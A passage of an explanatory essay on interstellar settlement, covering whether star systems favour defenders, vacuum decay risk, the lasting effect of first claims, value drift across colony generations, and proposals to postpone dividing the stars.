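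Unknown physics could overturn this analysis. Faster-than-light travel would remove the defender's warning, though it might also let defenders send help instantly. Some physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physical laws expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. If anyone could trigger it, no defence would work. Even a divided galaxy that was safe from conquest could be destroyed this way, and Stone points out that having many independent powers would make such a disaster more likely. If each star system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance that at least one system did so would be 63 percent with a million independent systems and close to 100 percent with a billion.

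### Whether early claims would last

If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first could keep it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the first division of the stars could shape everything afterwards. The groups that were strongest when settlement began could stay strong indefinitely if stars went to the first to arrive, and the richest bidders could make their wealth permanent if governments auctioned them. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Wiblin expects the decisive period to last a few million years, which is short compared with the age of the galaxy.

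Defence would only preserve divisions that already existed in the galaxy. If a single power controlled the solar system when the first probes left, it would have no rivals to defend against and could claim every star in reach. Distance would protect only rivals who had escaped in time, so the outcome on Earth or around the Sun could decide whether the galaxy had one owner or many.

The founding power might still lose control of its colonies. A message to the far side of the galaxy and back would take about 150,000 years. Stone expects cultures to diverge over such distances and considers a central galactic authority extremely unlikely unless something can travel faster than light. The defender's advantage would also help rebels, since a colony that could hold off a foreign attacker could also hold off the government that founded it.

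Sceptics of long-term planning object that the effects of today's choices will fade. MacAskill replies that values have changed in the past largely because people die and cannot choose what their successors will believe. A founding power could give every colony an AI committed to the same constitution, with stored copies of the original. Each colony could periodically reload a copy to check whether the working version had changed, and could design its new inhabitants to support the constitution.

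The number of steps between the founders and their last colony also matters. Economist Robin Hanson pictured settlers moving from star to star, with each generation of colonies competing to move on quickly. After enough moves, the colonies at the frontier might care about little except expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg think probes could reach nearly every star in two or three generations, which leaves much less room for this kind of selection. If values had a 99 percent chance of surviving each generation unchanged, they would have a 97 percent chance of surviving three generations, but only a 0.004 percent chance of surviving a thousand.

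Even with few generations of colonies, many changes could occur, because a colony could also change during the millions of years after its founding. Stored copies would help only if the colony kept consulting them and could not alter the checking system. If the safeguards worked, the colonies might all enforce the same rules without orders from the founders, even if they did not hear from one another for thousands of years. This could count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which allows enforced rules to take the place of a government. If the safeguards failed, one empire could become millions of independent powers, each hard for the others to conquer.

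Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests postponing the division of the stars. New space laws could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass now without much opposition, because hardly anyone expects to need it soon. Enforcing it would be harder, since inspectors would have to catch every launch. If a self-copying probe can weigh 30 grams, a single one that got through could be enough to settle a galaxy.
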